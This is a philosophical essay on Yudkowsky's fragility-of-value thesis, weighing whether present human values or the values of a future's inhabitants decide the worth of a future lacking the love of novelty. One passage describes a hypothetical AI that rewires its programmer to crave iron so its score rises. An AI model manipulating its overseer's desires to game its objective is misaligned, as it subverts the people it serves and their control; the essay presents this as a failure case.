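# Whose Values Decide Whether a Future Missing One Human Value Is Worthless

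## The thought experiment and the question of standpoint

The fragility of value is the thesis that a future could preserve nearly everything humans care about, lose one thing, and be worth almost nothing as a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in *Value is Fragile* (2009). His first example is a future without the human desire for novelty, in which a single superb experience repeats until the end of time. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, compares the loss to dialling a friend's telephone number with nine of the ten digits right, which does not reach a person 90 per cent similar to the friend.

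The minds living in that future would also lack the missing value, so they would not feel bored or wish for anything else. Many people today recoil from that future. The question is whose values, if anyone's, determine what it is worth. Yudkowsky came to this question from worries about powerful AI, but it does not depend on computers. It would also arise if a population edited its own tastes, and philosophers have long argued over the similar case of a person who has learned to be content with very little.

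### Three omission cases

An omission case is a thought experiment about a future shaped by every human value except one. Yudkowsky gives three in the essay, each about a single mind or agent.

The mind in his opening case has almost the whole of human morality, including the standards by which people revise their morals, but no desire to avoid repetition. It settles on one highly optimized experience and replays it forever, throughout the space it can reach. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), a companion essay, explains why such a mind would repeat itself. Any agent divides its effort between searching for better options and using the best one found so far. As the search yields less, an agent with no separate taste for variety shifts its effort to the best option and stays there. Humans keep exploring past that point because they like to. The mind repeats itself because it lacks this taste,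 not because it is stupid or wicked. The experience it replays scores highly on every other human value, and a person today might be very glad to have it once.

In the case of feelings without real objects, the mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy but does not require them to be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says that it has become its own experience machine, a device imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Correcting the mind's false beliefs would not help, since by stipulation it does not care whether the feelings are true. The case removes slightly more than a single value, because Yudkowsky adds that this future is also repetitive and that the mind's sense of incredible novelty is another false feeling.

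The remaining case keeps everything except the valuing of experience. An agent makes genuine discoveries, but nobody enjoys them, because neither the agent nor anything it has built is conscious. Yudkowsky admits that he does not quite know whether this is possible. The case also complicates the question of standpoint, because it is open to dispute whether an agent has a point of view if nobody feels its goals. The future without novelty avoids this problem because its inhabitants are conscious, need not be wrong about anything, and like their future. Most of the argument therefore relies on this repeating future.

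Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several human qualities would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though he does not claim this of every quality. His short list of such qualities, in *In Praise of Boredom*, has sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top.

### One mind or many

Yudkowsky has described the repeating future in two ways. In the 2009 essay, one mind replays its own experience. In a later interview, he described an AI that has every human value except boredom. It takes stars apart for raw material and builds civilizations of minds that live through the most exciting possible moment again and again. The LessWrong entry also describes a future with many individuals.

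How bad the repetition looks depends partly on whether the scenario involves one mind or many. With one mind, all the repetition occurs within a single life, and the natural objection is that a life should progress. With many minds, much of the repetition occurs across lives. If a million people each hear a great symphony, hardly anyone would say that only the first listener's pleasure counted. A critic of the many-minds version must either explain why identical experiences in different minds are worth less together than the sum of their individual values, or base the objection on the repetition within each life.

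The two versions also differ in who lacks the value. In the essay, the mind that lacks it also lives with the result. In the interview, the builder lacks it, and the minds it builds could in principle have kept ordinary human boredom. They would then be in torment, and nobody would defend their future. The puzzle arises only if the builder gives its creatures its own tastes. "Inhabitants" will therefore mean the minds that live in the imagined future, with the values they have there, whether there is one or a trillion.

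Neither version specifies whether the inhabitants remember the earlier plays. If they forget, they could still have a human dislike of repetition but never feel it. The case is harder if they remember and do not care, because they then know everything about their situation that a critic knows.

### Boredom as a feeling, novelty as a value

Yudkowsky distinguishes the feeling of boredom from the value people place on novelty, which can persist when they feel nothing in particular. He expects the emotion to depend on fairly crude signals, such as predictability, repetition and effort. The value is a preference for a steady trickle of new things for their own sake, which makes it what he calls a terminal value. Evolution may have produced boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but people now explore even when they gain nothing by it.

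Someone who valued novelty and took a pill against boredom might still think that a life made of one repeated afternoon was a waste. For someone who felt bored but didn't value novelty, boredom would only be an unpleasant feeling, and the pill would cure it completely. The inhabitants of the repeating future have neither the feeling nor the value, so we can't say that they suffer from tedium or that deep down they think poorly of their lives.

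A contributor to *against against boredom*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that editing boredom out of people would serve their feelings and not their well-being. This may be right, but it assumes that well-being includes something beyond what the edited people would feel or want, and a defender of the inhabitants will deny that.

What has to vary is also less obvious than it seems. Changing the shade of a few pixels does not make an old video game new, and it is no misfortune to repeat the same breathing motions for eighty years. Yudkowsky proposes exempting low-level processes that support everything else, like breathing, and very general activities, like thinking, whose contents can vary endlessly. Variety matters for activities between these two levels, and such an activity counts as new if it contains something to learn that earlier insights do not cover. He illustrates the difficulty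 with a conscious chess program. Every game seems new to the program until it gains the ability to watch its own code run and finds the same routine sorting the same kind of list on every move.

So what counts as the same depends on who is judging. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with a finer sense of difference, who would find plenty of variety in what looks to humans like one endless game. He also imagines stricter aliens, who would look at one day of one human life and not bother with the rest. Nate Soares uses the same structure in a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In the parable, galaxies full of people having strange and different kinds of fun look richly varied to us but about the same to an agent that wants only titanium cubes.

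Humans today may also disagree among themselves about boredom, the value that the thought experiment removes. Readers who commented on *In Praise of Boredom* suspected that the standard was Yudkowsky's own and not humanity's. One wrote that plenty of people seem happy to win by the same method year after year, and another pointed to those who can play Mario Kart thousands of times. A third answered that such lives probably change more than they appear to, and that the people living them would find true video-game repetition unbearable. A comment thread is weak evidence, and the third reader's answer seems right about most people. But one commenter saw no reason to refuse permanent bliss once every duty to others was done.

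### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers shows where the two sets of values differ. Suppose the alternative to the repeating future is a varied future with 1,000 different good episodes worth 7 each, while the repeating future has one episode worth 10, played 1,000 times. The repeated episode scores higher because the repeating future's builder could pick the very best one, whereas a varied future has to include many that are merely very good.

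If repeats count for nothing, the varied future scores 7,000 and the repeating future scores 10. If every play counts in full, the varied future still scores 7,000, but the repeating future scores 10,000. Each set of values ranks its own future first. Both sides agree about the value of each individual episode, including that the 10 is better than any of the 7s. They disagree only about how to add up those values, so present people can't change the inhabitants' minds by pointing out a fact they have missed.

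Suppose each repeat keeps a fraction *d* of the worth of the first play. The repeating future then scores 10 + 9,990*d*, which overtakes 7,000 when *d* is about 0.7. Someone can therefore prefer the varied future while thinking that repeats are worth quite a lot. Yudkowsky's claim that the repeating future is worth almost nothing is stronger, and an ordinary liking for variety does not commit anyone to it. It requires a *d* very close to zero, because even at 0.1 the repeating future scores 1,009, about a seventh of the varied future's score.

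The disagreement is lopsided, too. By the inhabitants' count, the varied future is a respectable second best, with 70 per cent of the value of their own. By the strict count, the repeating future has one seven-hundredth of the value of the varied one. (All this supposes that episodes have scores and that the scores add up, which many philosophers would dispute.)

### Three questions in one

The question of whose judgment counts contains at least three separate questions. The first is about truth. When someone says that the repeating future is nearly worthless, whose values, if any, make the statement true or false? The second is about evidence, or whose opinion gives good grounds for believing the statement. A doctor's opinion is excellent evidence that a patient has measles, but it doesn't make the diagnosis true. Similarly, the inhabitants may be the best witnesses to what the repeated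 experience is like, and people today may be the best witnesses to what the inhabitants are missing, even if neither group's approval makes anything valuable. The third question is practical. Whose values should guide those who choose now, before any inhabitants exist? Present people can act only on their own motives, but those motives don't necessarily determine what the future is worth. Parents use their own judgment when they choose for a small child, yet they may still be aiming at whatever the child will come to care about.

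Statements of the fragility thesis mix these questions. When Yudkowsky writes that a future cut off from human values will contain "almost nothing of worth", he seems to be making a claim about truth, but he also writes that "you wouldn't mourn" its loss, which is a claim about the reader. The LessWrong entry defines fragility by results that most of us "would now consider" unacceptable. Read strictly, that is a prediction about present opinion, and a defender of the inhabitants can accept it without conceding anything.

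Yudkowsky and Soares later say that by "valuable" they mean valuable in a broad cosmopolitan sense that includes weird alien civilizations, not just by the standards of people in the twenty-first century. They allow that minds with no interest in variety might one day add something to a diverse universe, provided that no such mind controls all of it. An imaginary objector in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay had already made a cosmopolitan argument against him, that agents nothing like us could find great value in their own goals and that it is provincial to judge those goals less valuable. Yudkowsky replies that he welcomes strange aliens, and that wanting a universe with many kinds of minds is itself a human value.

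What is good for the inhabitants may also differ from what makes a world good. A library with a thousand copies of one excellent novel and nothing else would suit a thousand readers who want no other book, but it would still be a poor library. A critic could similarly say that each life in the repeating future goes well for the person living it, while the world as a whole is poor. Or the critic could say that the lives themselves go badly, however content people are, but would then need an account of well-being on which people can be wrong about their own lives throughout. The critic has more reason to make this bolder claim in the one-mind version, where the life and the world are nearly the same. In the future without experience, nothing is good for anyone, yet someone might still hold that a universe of real discoveries is better than an empty one. Yudkowsky disagrees, because he thinks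 a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, cites Calhoun's 2015 distinction between views that evaluate lives by agent-dependent standards and views that use agent-independent ones. For imagined futures, the agent-dependent views divide again, because the agents could be present people or the future's inhabitants. One view takes the present standpoint and judges a future by the values people hold now, or would hold after reflection that starts from those values. Another takes the inhabitants' standpoint and judges a future by the values of those who live in it. A third view holds that futures have standpoint-independent value, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them, so present people and inhabitants could both be mistaken. Mixed views combine the two standpoints. For instance, the inhabitants'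 values might determine how well their lives go, while present values determine which futures to bring about.

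## The view that present human values set the standard

On this view, the repeating future is nearly worthless if it fails by the values people hold now or would reach through reflection starting from them. The inhabitants' contentment may count for something, but only as much as present values allow. Yudkowsky defends the view by arguing that only human minds contain a criterion for telling improvement from mere change, that the wish to welcome strange successors is itself a human value, and that the word "good" names a standard that doesn't change when people's values do. The first two claims are easier to accept than the third, but they give the view less support.

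### A criterion of improvement

*Value is Fragile* argues that a change in values counts as an improvement only by some criterion, and that the relevant criterion exists only in human brains. This is its reply to someone who grants that the repeating future offends people today but still calls it progress, because values have often changed for the better and the love of novelty may one day look like childish restlessness. An engineer who drops an old design rule to build a better mousetrap is serving a more basic aim. Without such an aim, no arrangement of the wood would be better than any other. Yudkowsky contrasts humans with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It would fill the universe with paperclips, and better values would not spontaneously appear to correct it.

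People who defend the repeating future also appeal to human values. They may say that losing the taste for novelty spares everyone frustration or lets everyone have the best experience there is, but humans already care about frustration and enjoyment. The defenders are weighing some human values against others rather than judging them from a neutral standpoint.

This argument concerns who is able to judge, and it doesn't follow that the criterion in our brains makes the judgment true. If human brains were the only things in the universe that represented the proof that there is no largest prime number, the proof would still be valid after they all stopped working. Someone who believes in standpoint-independent value can accept everything Yudkowsky says about brains and add that brains are how people detect value.

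The paperclip comparison also makes the argument look stronger than it is. The inhabitants of the repeating future have kept almost all of human morality and of what Yudkowsky calls "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals. They could debate whether a change in their laws was an advance, and would agree with us in nearly every case. Yudkowsky's description of a universe of paperclips as moral noise does not fit these inhabitants. They have a standard for improvement that differs from ours on one point, and the argument gives no reason to prefer ours.

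### The wish for strange successors

A more generous critic wants the future to go its own way, because it seems small-minded to bind it to the tastes of one species. Yudkowsky answers that such generosity is a human value too. He suggests in *Value is Fragile* that when people imagine alien civilizations, they unknowingly fill them with conscious beings who enjoy themselves, learn things and do not repeat one experience forever. They don't think of a universe of paperclips, which is just as alien. People overlook how much their own values have shaped what they imagine because nothing in it offends them.

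Yudkowsky seems right about where the wish comes from, but its origin doesn't determine what would satisfy it. Parents who want their daughter to choose her own career fulfil their own wish by letting her preference decide. Present people could similarly want later minds to get whatever those minds value, and the repeating future would satisfy that wish very well. If that future is still nearly worthless overall, present people must care far more about variety than about deferring to their successors. To show that they do, Yudkowsky needs evidence about what humans value, and the human origin of the wish to defer is not such evidence.

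The English philosopher Bernard Williams supported the present standpoint in a different way in "The Human Prejudice", which answers the charge that favouring human beings because they are human is a bias like racism. He argued that humans matter to us, and that people who favour them need not believe that they also matter to the universe, which has no point of view from which anything could matter. He also imagined well-meaning and more capable aliens whose plans for the world would override our own, and suggested that the question for a human would then be which side to be on.

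Taking a side answers the practical question of whose values should guide those who choose. A person can side with humanity without thinking the other side is mistaken, and doing so is a much weaker position than calling the repeating future nearly worthless. Loyalty to humans is also different from loyalty to human values. If the inhabitants of that future are our own descendants, edited to be free of boredom, they have a fair claim to belong to the side Williams would take.

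### A fixed question

If the inhabitants' approval does not make their future any better, the reason must be what "good" means. Yudkowsky explained his view of that meaning in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). The philosopher Toby Ord had summarized Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because he thinks that wanting something, even with full information, does not make it right.

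Yudkowsky explains the difference with an AI told to do what its programmer wants. It scores 20 if the programmer weakly desires X and 20 units of X exist. It scores 60 if the programmer strongly desires Y and 30 units of Y exist. X is hard to obtain, while Y might be iron atoms. The AI therefore rewires the programmer to crave iron and produces a great deal of it. He says this destroys the world, even though the AI has followed its instruction perfectly.

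He then compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator computes the sum of 2 and 3, so a display of 6 would be an error. The other calculator computes what it will itself display, so any display would be correct. Yudkowsky argues that people who deliberate resemble the ordinary calculator. They ask what will keep their friends from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand other things, rather than what they will end up deciding. Together these form one question that nobody can write out in full, and "right" names its answer. Arguments may change people's most basic values, and even their idea of what counts as a moral argument, but every such change develops from one starting point.

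If novelty is part of what we mean by "good", removing the love of novelty from every mind would not change what is good, just as 2 plus 3 would still be 5 if everyone forgot how to add. The inhabitants of that future would no longer be asking what is good in our sense of the word.

On this account, it is also no coincidence that blind evolution gave humans the right values out of all the possible ones, because "right" gets its meaning from human values. Otherwise, the match would be astonishing luck. But any other species could explain its own match in the same way.

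Ord was not satisfied, and in the discussion below the essay he asked where each person's question comes from and whether it must be tied to a particular time. If someone's preferences change late in life, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she mistaken at one of the two times? Does it matter whether better information caused the change? To answer him, the account has to distinguish learning from having one's values overwritten. The builder of the repeating future left novelty out, so nobody there learned that it was unimportant. But people who started from our standards could argue themselves out of caring about novelty over several centuries, and their future might count as good even if it contained exactly the same experiences as the repeating one.

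Another commenter doubted that people object to acquiring desires that are easier to satisfy, since students of ascetic philosophies seem to want that. Someone replied that ascetics change only their means, not their deepest aims, but admitted that this would be hard to test.

### Lewis on what we are disposed to value

The American philosopher David Lewis had tied value to human psychology nearly two decades earlier. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) held that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that, for Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when a person has "full imaginative acquaintance" with it.

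To apply this test to the repeating future, people today would have to imagine living in it as fully as possible and notice whether they wanted to want such a life. Many would probably say no. But people living in that future would not be bored, so anyone who imagines being bored there has not imagined it fully. People may therefore judge the repeating future more favorably under this test than they would at first reaction.

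Yudkowsky and Lewis differ over what would follow if people had other dispositions. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would then have been values, but that it comes "too close for comfort". Yudkowsky avoids the implication by tying the word "good" to the values that its speakers actually start from. A kingdom might similarly define the foot as the length of the king's foot on a certain day. If the king's feet later swelled, a foot would be as long as before. But if he had been born with smaller feet, his subjects would have used the word for a shorter length, with just as much right. Fixing what "good" refers to works in the same way. It stops a change in our values from changing what is good, but it does not show that we have more right to the word than people with other starting values would have had.

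Lewis also denied that values could differ from what we are disposed to value, and he asked doubters for a detailed case. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, responds with the example of a person who cares about very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. People could care about novelty in the same way. They might recoil from the repeating future and still wonder whether their reaction reflected anything more than restlessness. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though it might serve as a proposal to reform the concept. The inhabitants of the repeating future could reject such a proposal.

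A standard that also bound the inhabitants would avoid this difficulty. In the same symposium as Lewis, Smith (1989) suggested that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. One such principle, in his example, is that relieving someone's pain when you can is to that extent desirable. Every rational creature who reasoned in this way would share the resulting desire, so nobody could appeal to a different standard.

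This helps a critic of the repeating future only if reason also demands variety, and Yudkowsky denies that it does. He thinks human boredom is a particular product of evolution that most possible minds would lack. The principle about pain doesn't help either, because nobody in the repeating future is suffering. Smith allows that there may be no valid principles of the kind he needs, in which case he might prefer a relativist version of the theory.

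### Moral Twin Earth

The inhabitants can make the same argument about fixed reference using their own word "good". Their values count replays in full, so they could say that if someone had given them a craving for novelty, they would merely have lost interest in what is good. In the worked example, each side ranked its own future first. If each side's "good" refers to its own standard, both rankings are true, just as "I am hungry" can be true when I say it and "I am not" can be true when you say it.

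Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment to show what is wrong with results like this. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling arguing about "water" would stop once they learned the chemistry, because they had been talking about two liquids. People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth both use "good" and "right" to guide their choices and to criticize one another, but the words track different things. In one population they might track good consequences, and in the other the performance of duties. After the two populations learn this, they still seem to disagree about what is right, rather than to have been talking about different subjects. A theory on which their words refer to different properties cannot explain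 why.

Horgan and Timmons argued against identifying moral properties with natural ones. Holland (2001), in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, applied the test to dispositional theories, which include Lewis's.

Defenders of fixed reference can reply that people can conflict without contradicting each other. Two sisters who inherit a house may agree on every fact about it, though one wants to live in it and the other to sell it. Present people and the builder of the repeating future want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, and this conflict could explain why they seem to disagree about what is good. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer fits this reply, because he describes it as comparing only numbers of paperclips and so reaching no false conclusion about morality.

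The reply is convincing about paperclips but less so about the inhabitants. They would argue about fairness and kindness much as we do, give weight to the same considerations, and use "good" for the same purposes. It is hard to believe that we and they would be talking about the same thing in all those discussions and about different things only when discussing repetition. The omission cases are therefore a harder test for fixed reference than the paperclip maximizer, because they leave so much of human morality in place.

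Ord and another commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* thought the position was simply relativism. The other commenter said there is a fact about whether an action is good by a given person's set of concerns, but nothing outside these sets makes one set more correct than another.

Smith suggests that people committed to etiquette do not really think that those who don't care about it are making a mistake. They can say "He isn't one of us" and ignore him. If "good" has a fixed reference for each group, present people seem to stand in roughly this relation to the inhabitants of the repeating future, though with far more at stake. Present people can truthfully call that future nearly worthless and do everything in their power to prevent it, but they cannot say that its inhabitants have got anything wrong.

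### The Victorian objection

According to Jonathan Glover, the philosopher J. L. Mackie once remarked that Victorians with genetic engineering would have made us more pious and patriotic. The Victorians could have used every step of Yudkowsky's argument. Their criterion of improvement and their hopes for progress were Victorian, and their standard of "good" included piety. By that standard, a future of kind and clever unbelievers might have seemed worthless, like a telephone number with one wrong digit.

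Yudkowsky (2004) had already raised the problem himself in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he imagines Americans of 1800 confronted with the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might question whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He also predicts that something about humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. This weakens the omission cases as evidence, because if people would also recoil from some good futures, their recoil from the repeating future cannot show by itself that it is bad.

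Yudkowsky's answer depends on metamorals, the ways people correct themselves. He thinks people should pass these on along with their current list of virtues. He tries to spell this out in coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for the first question a very powerful AI should answer. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act where the resulting wishes agree.

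Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one clear sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he grew in that direction, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

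The Victorians' wish for pious descendants rested partly on beliefs about God, and their patriotism partly on beliefs about foreigners. If some of those beliefs were false, better-informed Victorians might have dropped the aims that depended on them. Many also held ideals of fairness that conflicted with how they treated other people, and they might have changed to resolve that conflict. A future without compulsory piety could therefore still preserve what mattered in their values.

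This answer deals with values that rest on a mistake or clash with something the person cares about more deeply. But a Victorian might have treasured reverence for its own sake, known all the relevant facts and felt no such clash. Reflection would give him no reason to change his mind, and our less reverent world would still be poor by his standard. We could say his verdict does not bind us because we use "good" for a different standard, but the inhabitants of the repeating future could dismiss our verdict on the same grounds. Yudkowsky says that people value novelty for its own sake, so the loss of novelty, which is the case he most needs to win, resembles the Victorian's loss of reverence, which his answer does not cover.

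The standard also depends on when someone consults human values. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* imagined that malicious powers had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, whether as killer or victim. An AI that had fixed its standard beforehand would still reject murder, but a standard fixed in 1870 might have preserved Victorian values. If the AI kept updating its standard, it could follow moral progress, but it would also approve of the reprogramming. Extrapolation is meant to avoid both outcomes by starting from people at one date and modelling the growth they would endorse.

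Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. A judge from 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000, but without a judge, a faulty extrapolation might produce the repeating future. Yudkowsky treats neither choice as trivial and leaves the question open.

His best answer to the charge of small-mindedness is an argument about fairness. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely feared they might be wrong. He would tell them not to trust their present selves and to extrapolate from all of humanity. He expects they would give him the same advice, although they would also expect the result to favour Islam. People with opposed values can therefore agree on a procedure without agreeing on what its result will be. That is a good reason for living people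 to accept the procedure, but it gives the inhabitants little reason to, because the extrapolation starts from people who exist when the AI begins its work. The inhabitants' values count only if present people, on reflection, would want them to.

### Which humans?

Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition of value raises. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that the answer may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. At the extreme, someone who calls a thing valuable may be speaking only for himself.

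The economist Robin Hanson raised this worry about novelty. He was among the readers of *In Praise of Boredom* who suspected that the kind of novelty it prizes was Yudkowsky's own taste. Such differences in taste could change which future a person prefers. In the worked example, someone who thinks a repeat keeps 80 per cent of the worth of the first play would prefer the repeating future, while someone who puts the figure at 1 per cent would find it nearly worthless beside the varied one. Both people could be alive today, and if reflection did not lead them to agree, there would be no single verdict of present human values for the inhabitants to reject.

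The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the fragility of value would divide humans from one another as well as from machines. If one small difference in values can ruin a future that a powerful agent has shaped, then small differences between two thoughtful people might make each find the other's ideal future almost worthless. Yudkowsky could answer that human values converge closely on reflection, but he would need much more evidence than our belonging to one species. He could also say that only a few differences are serious enough to ruin a future, but boredom is high on his own list of serious ones, and Hanson's comment is about boredom.

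Yudkowsky expected some disagreement. In his proposal, coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He also suggested requiring less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one, although he later moved this rule out of the AI's starting instructions and treated it as something humanity might choose to add. A universe filled with replays of a single experience is a very narrow target, and people who disagree widely about how much variety a good life needs could still agree not to aim for it.

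## The view that the inhabitants' values set the standard

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that the problem is to design a world that those who live in it will like, not one that "people as they now are" will like. He thought readers were wrong to judge an imagined society, as they usually do, by whether they would like to live there. The repeating future easily passes Skinner's test, because its inhabitants like it and want nothing else. If their values set the standard, the fact that people today recoil from that future has no bearing on its worth.

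Skinner distrusted people's present tastes because they have learned them. He explained behaviour by reinforcement, in which an action's consequences make it more likely to recur. He thought that someone who objects "I wouldn't like it" is treating his own conditioning as a set of established values, and that a world built to please people today would only preserve the status quo.

But the inhabitants' tastes have a history too, because their builder made them indifferent to repetition. If conditioning discredits a taste, it discredits theirs along with ours, and nobody's liking can set the standard. Skinner avoids this result by arguing that people will like the better world because its designers have considered what is most reinforcing. On that account, the inhabitants' approval is a sign that the design is good but doesn't make it good.

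### Adjusting people to their world

In *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, a book about genetic engineering and the control of the brain, Glover (1984) argues that people's moral claims do not depend on when they live, before turning to Skinner's claim. He borrows an example from the philosophers R. and V. Routley. Someone puts a thin container of toxic, explosive gas on a crowded bus with a long route, knowing it will probably break and kill passengers. That person could not defend the act by saying that the victims had not yet boarded when the container was loaded.

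One of the bad excuses the Routleys imagine is that passengers near the end of the route may be a different type of people, who do not mind dying. The excuse is feeble because the sender has no reason to believe it. But the corresponding claim about the repeating future is true by stipulation, since its inhabitants do not mind the repetition. Equal concern for future people requires us to give the inhabitants' interests full weight, but it does not determine what those interests are, so it does not settle whose values count.

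Glover thinks our ideas about how to give distant descendants a good life are very likely to be wildly wrong, while our ideas about what would be disastrous for them are probably about right. He therefore opposes planning utopias for them, and Mackie's remark about the Victorians is one of his reasons. The repeating future fits neither category well. Nobody in it suffers, so it is not a disaster like cancer or radiation, but many people today would not say its inhabitants have good lives.

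Glover then considers a planner who can design people as well as their surroundings. Critics of utopias say that later generations will not share the planner's outlook, and that moulding people takes away their control over what they become. This planner responds by designing people who share the outlook and place no value on such control. Glover calls this strategy utopian adjustment, and the builder of the repeating future has carried it out completely.

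Glover's main reply is that the planner's defence has "the alarming property of silencing any objection to anything". It would make slavery acceptable if someone designed people who liked being slaves. A defender of the inhabitants could answer that most of the horror of slavery lies in the misery and resistance of real slaves, and that we still react to the imagined case as if it involved both, even though it stipulates that it doesn't. Glover anticipates this answer. He accepts that critics can no longer appeal to frustration or despair, and says they must hold that a self-directed life has value apart from the contentment it brings.

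Glover does not think freedom is the whole answer. He imagines Sisyphus Mark Three, a version of the man in Greek myth who must forever push a stone uphill, redesigned so that he wants to roll the stone. Designing him did not override his wishes, because he had none beforehand, and nobody would prevent him from stopping if he wanted to. Glover then fills a world with such people. One hops in complicated patterns, another builds towers out of marzipan, and another knits huge maps of the moon. They are free, contented and different from one another, but Glover calls their world the Human Zoo and thinks something is wrong with the quality of their lives. In Sisyphus's case, he says, the problem is the narrow range of his desires.

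The inhabitants of the repeating future have a better case than Sisyphus. They value almost as wide a range of things as we do, though they do only a narrow range of things. If the fault in Sisyphus's life is that he wants so little, their lives may not have that fault.

Glover also asks whether judgments of quality are merely prejudice, and proposes a check he calls the symmetry test. Under this test, one state is probably better than another if people who have experienced both prefer it, whichever state they are in when asked. Being without a headache passes the test. Neither the repeating future nor the varied one would pass, because a person who gained or lost the love of novelty on moving between them would presumably prefer the one he had ended up in. Glover admits that the test can never count decisively against a world that makes people prefer it. When the test doesn't settle the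 question, he thinks people have to rely on the values they have.

A reviewer of Glover's book in the London Review of Books thought this was less of a concession than it sounds. You can love someone while knowing that, in other circumstances, you would have loved somebody else, and the reviewer suggested that people can be attached to human nature as it is in the same way. This is a good defence against Skinner's charge of bias. But it doesn't give present people any authority over the inhabitants, because people who love their own spouses don't conclude that others are wrong to love someone different.

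### What a person could care about

A stronger case for the inhabitants, independent of Skinner's psychology, begins with Peter Railton's 1986 argument that what is good for a person must connect with what that person could care about. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, lists this among the usual reasons for basing well-being on desire. In a paper in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, eds., 1998), J. David Velleman derives a similar requirement from the principle that "ought" implies "can": if people cannot care about something, it cannot be true that they ought to.

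Novelty does not meet this requirement for the inhabitants. They know what novelty is and could list the differences between two afternoons as well as anyone, but those differences do not matter to them. Telling them that their lives go badly for lack of variety would be like telling a man who has never cared for stamps that his life is worse without a stamp collection.

How much the requirement protects the inhabitants depends on what "could" means. A surgeon might give an inhabitant the love of novelty, and in that sense the inhabitant could care about novelty. Connie Rosati, whom Dietz quotes, rejects this sense. She says a person might come to care about many things after hypnosis or brain surgery, but those things may be just as alien to her as the things she cannot care about at all, because "she has been made to fit them".

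Rosati's remark supports the inhabitants' standpoint if their builder designed them from the start, because the repeated experience was never alien to any earlier self. If they are ordinary people whom someone edited, the remark counts against the editing, because the life of replays was alien to them beforehand. The inhabitants' standpoint is therefore easier to defend for newly created minds than for edited ones, even if the two futures look exactly alike from then on.

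The requirement is also only a necessary condition for something to be good for a person. It rules out saying that the inhabitants are worse off for lacking variety, but it does not establish that the thousandth replay does them any good. It applies to people's welfare, not to the worth of the world they live in. Someone could accept everything Railton says and still think the repeating future is a poor one, even though its inhabitants are fortunate.

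Readers often failed to separate these questions when they argued about boredom in response to *Utopic Nightmares*, a 2021 LessWrong post. The post imagines a civilization that gives everyone the best possible genes and upbringing, and so ends up with identical people. The author admits to some horror at the idea, but adds that even a reasonably smart person from the past would be horrified by the present. When a reader objected that such a population would be boring, the author replied, "Boring matters if they consider it a negative". People who could edit their own emotions would not have to see it that way. Designers might even create beings who valued an experience more each time they repeated it.

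Another reader answered that a steady or endlessly repeating existence was morally equivalent to death. When asked why this was objectively true, he said it was a value judgment and that creativity was one of his ultimate values. He also said he would find it repugnant to alter his own mind to stop caring about learning new things. His repugnance is a good reason for him to refuse the change, but it gives someone who never had his values no reason to regret lacking them.

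The author's own position is weaker than it first appears. The author thinks people value new experiences because they would otherwise be bored, but this overlooks Yudkowsky's distinction between the feeling of boredom and the value of novelty. The author also suggests that if happiness is what we value, we could produce it directly instead of through a variety of people. That argument judges the future by happiness, which is a value of present people, and the inhabitants' approval of their lives matters only because it is a way of being happy.

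### The addict with a lifetime's supply

If satisfied desires make a life go well, it seems anyone could improve a life by adding desires that are easy to satisfy. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, tests this idea with an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is not painful unless it goes unmet for an hour, and the dose brings no pleasure. You always have an ample supply. The rest of your day goes on as before.

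Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. To put numbers on his addiction case, suppose each morning's craving counts for 10 and your standing wish not to be an addict counts for 100. After eleven mornings the satisfied cravings add up to 110, so a summative theory implies that the injection has made your life better. Parfit finds this implausible, as most people would.

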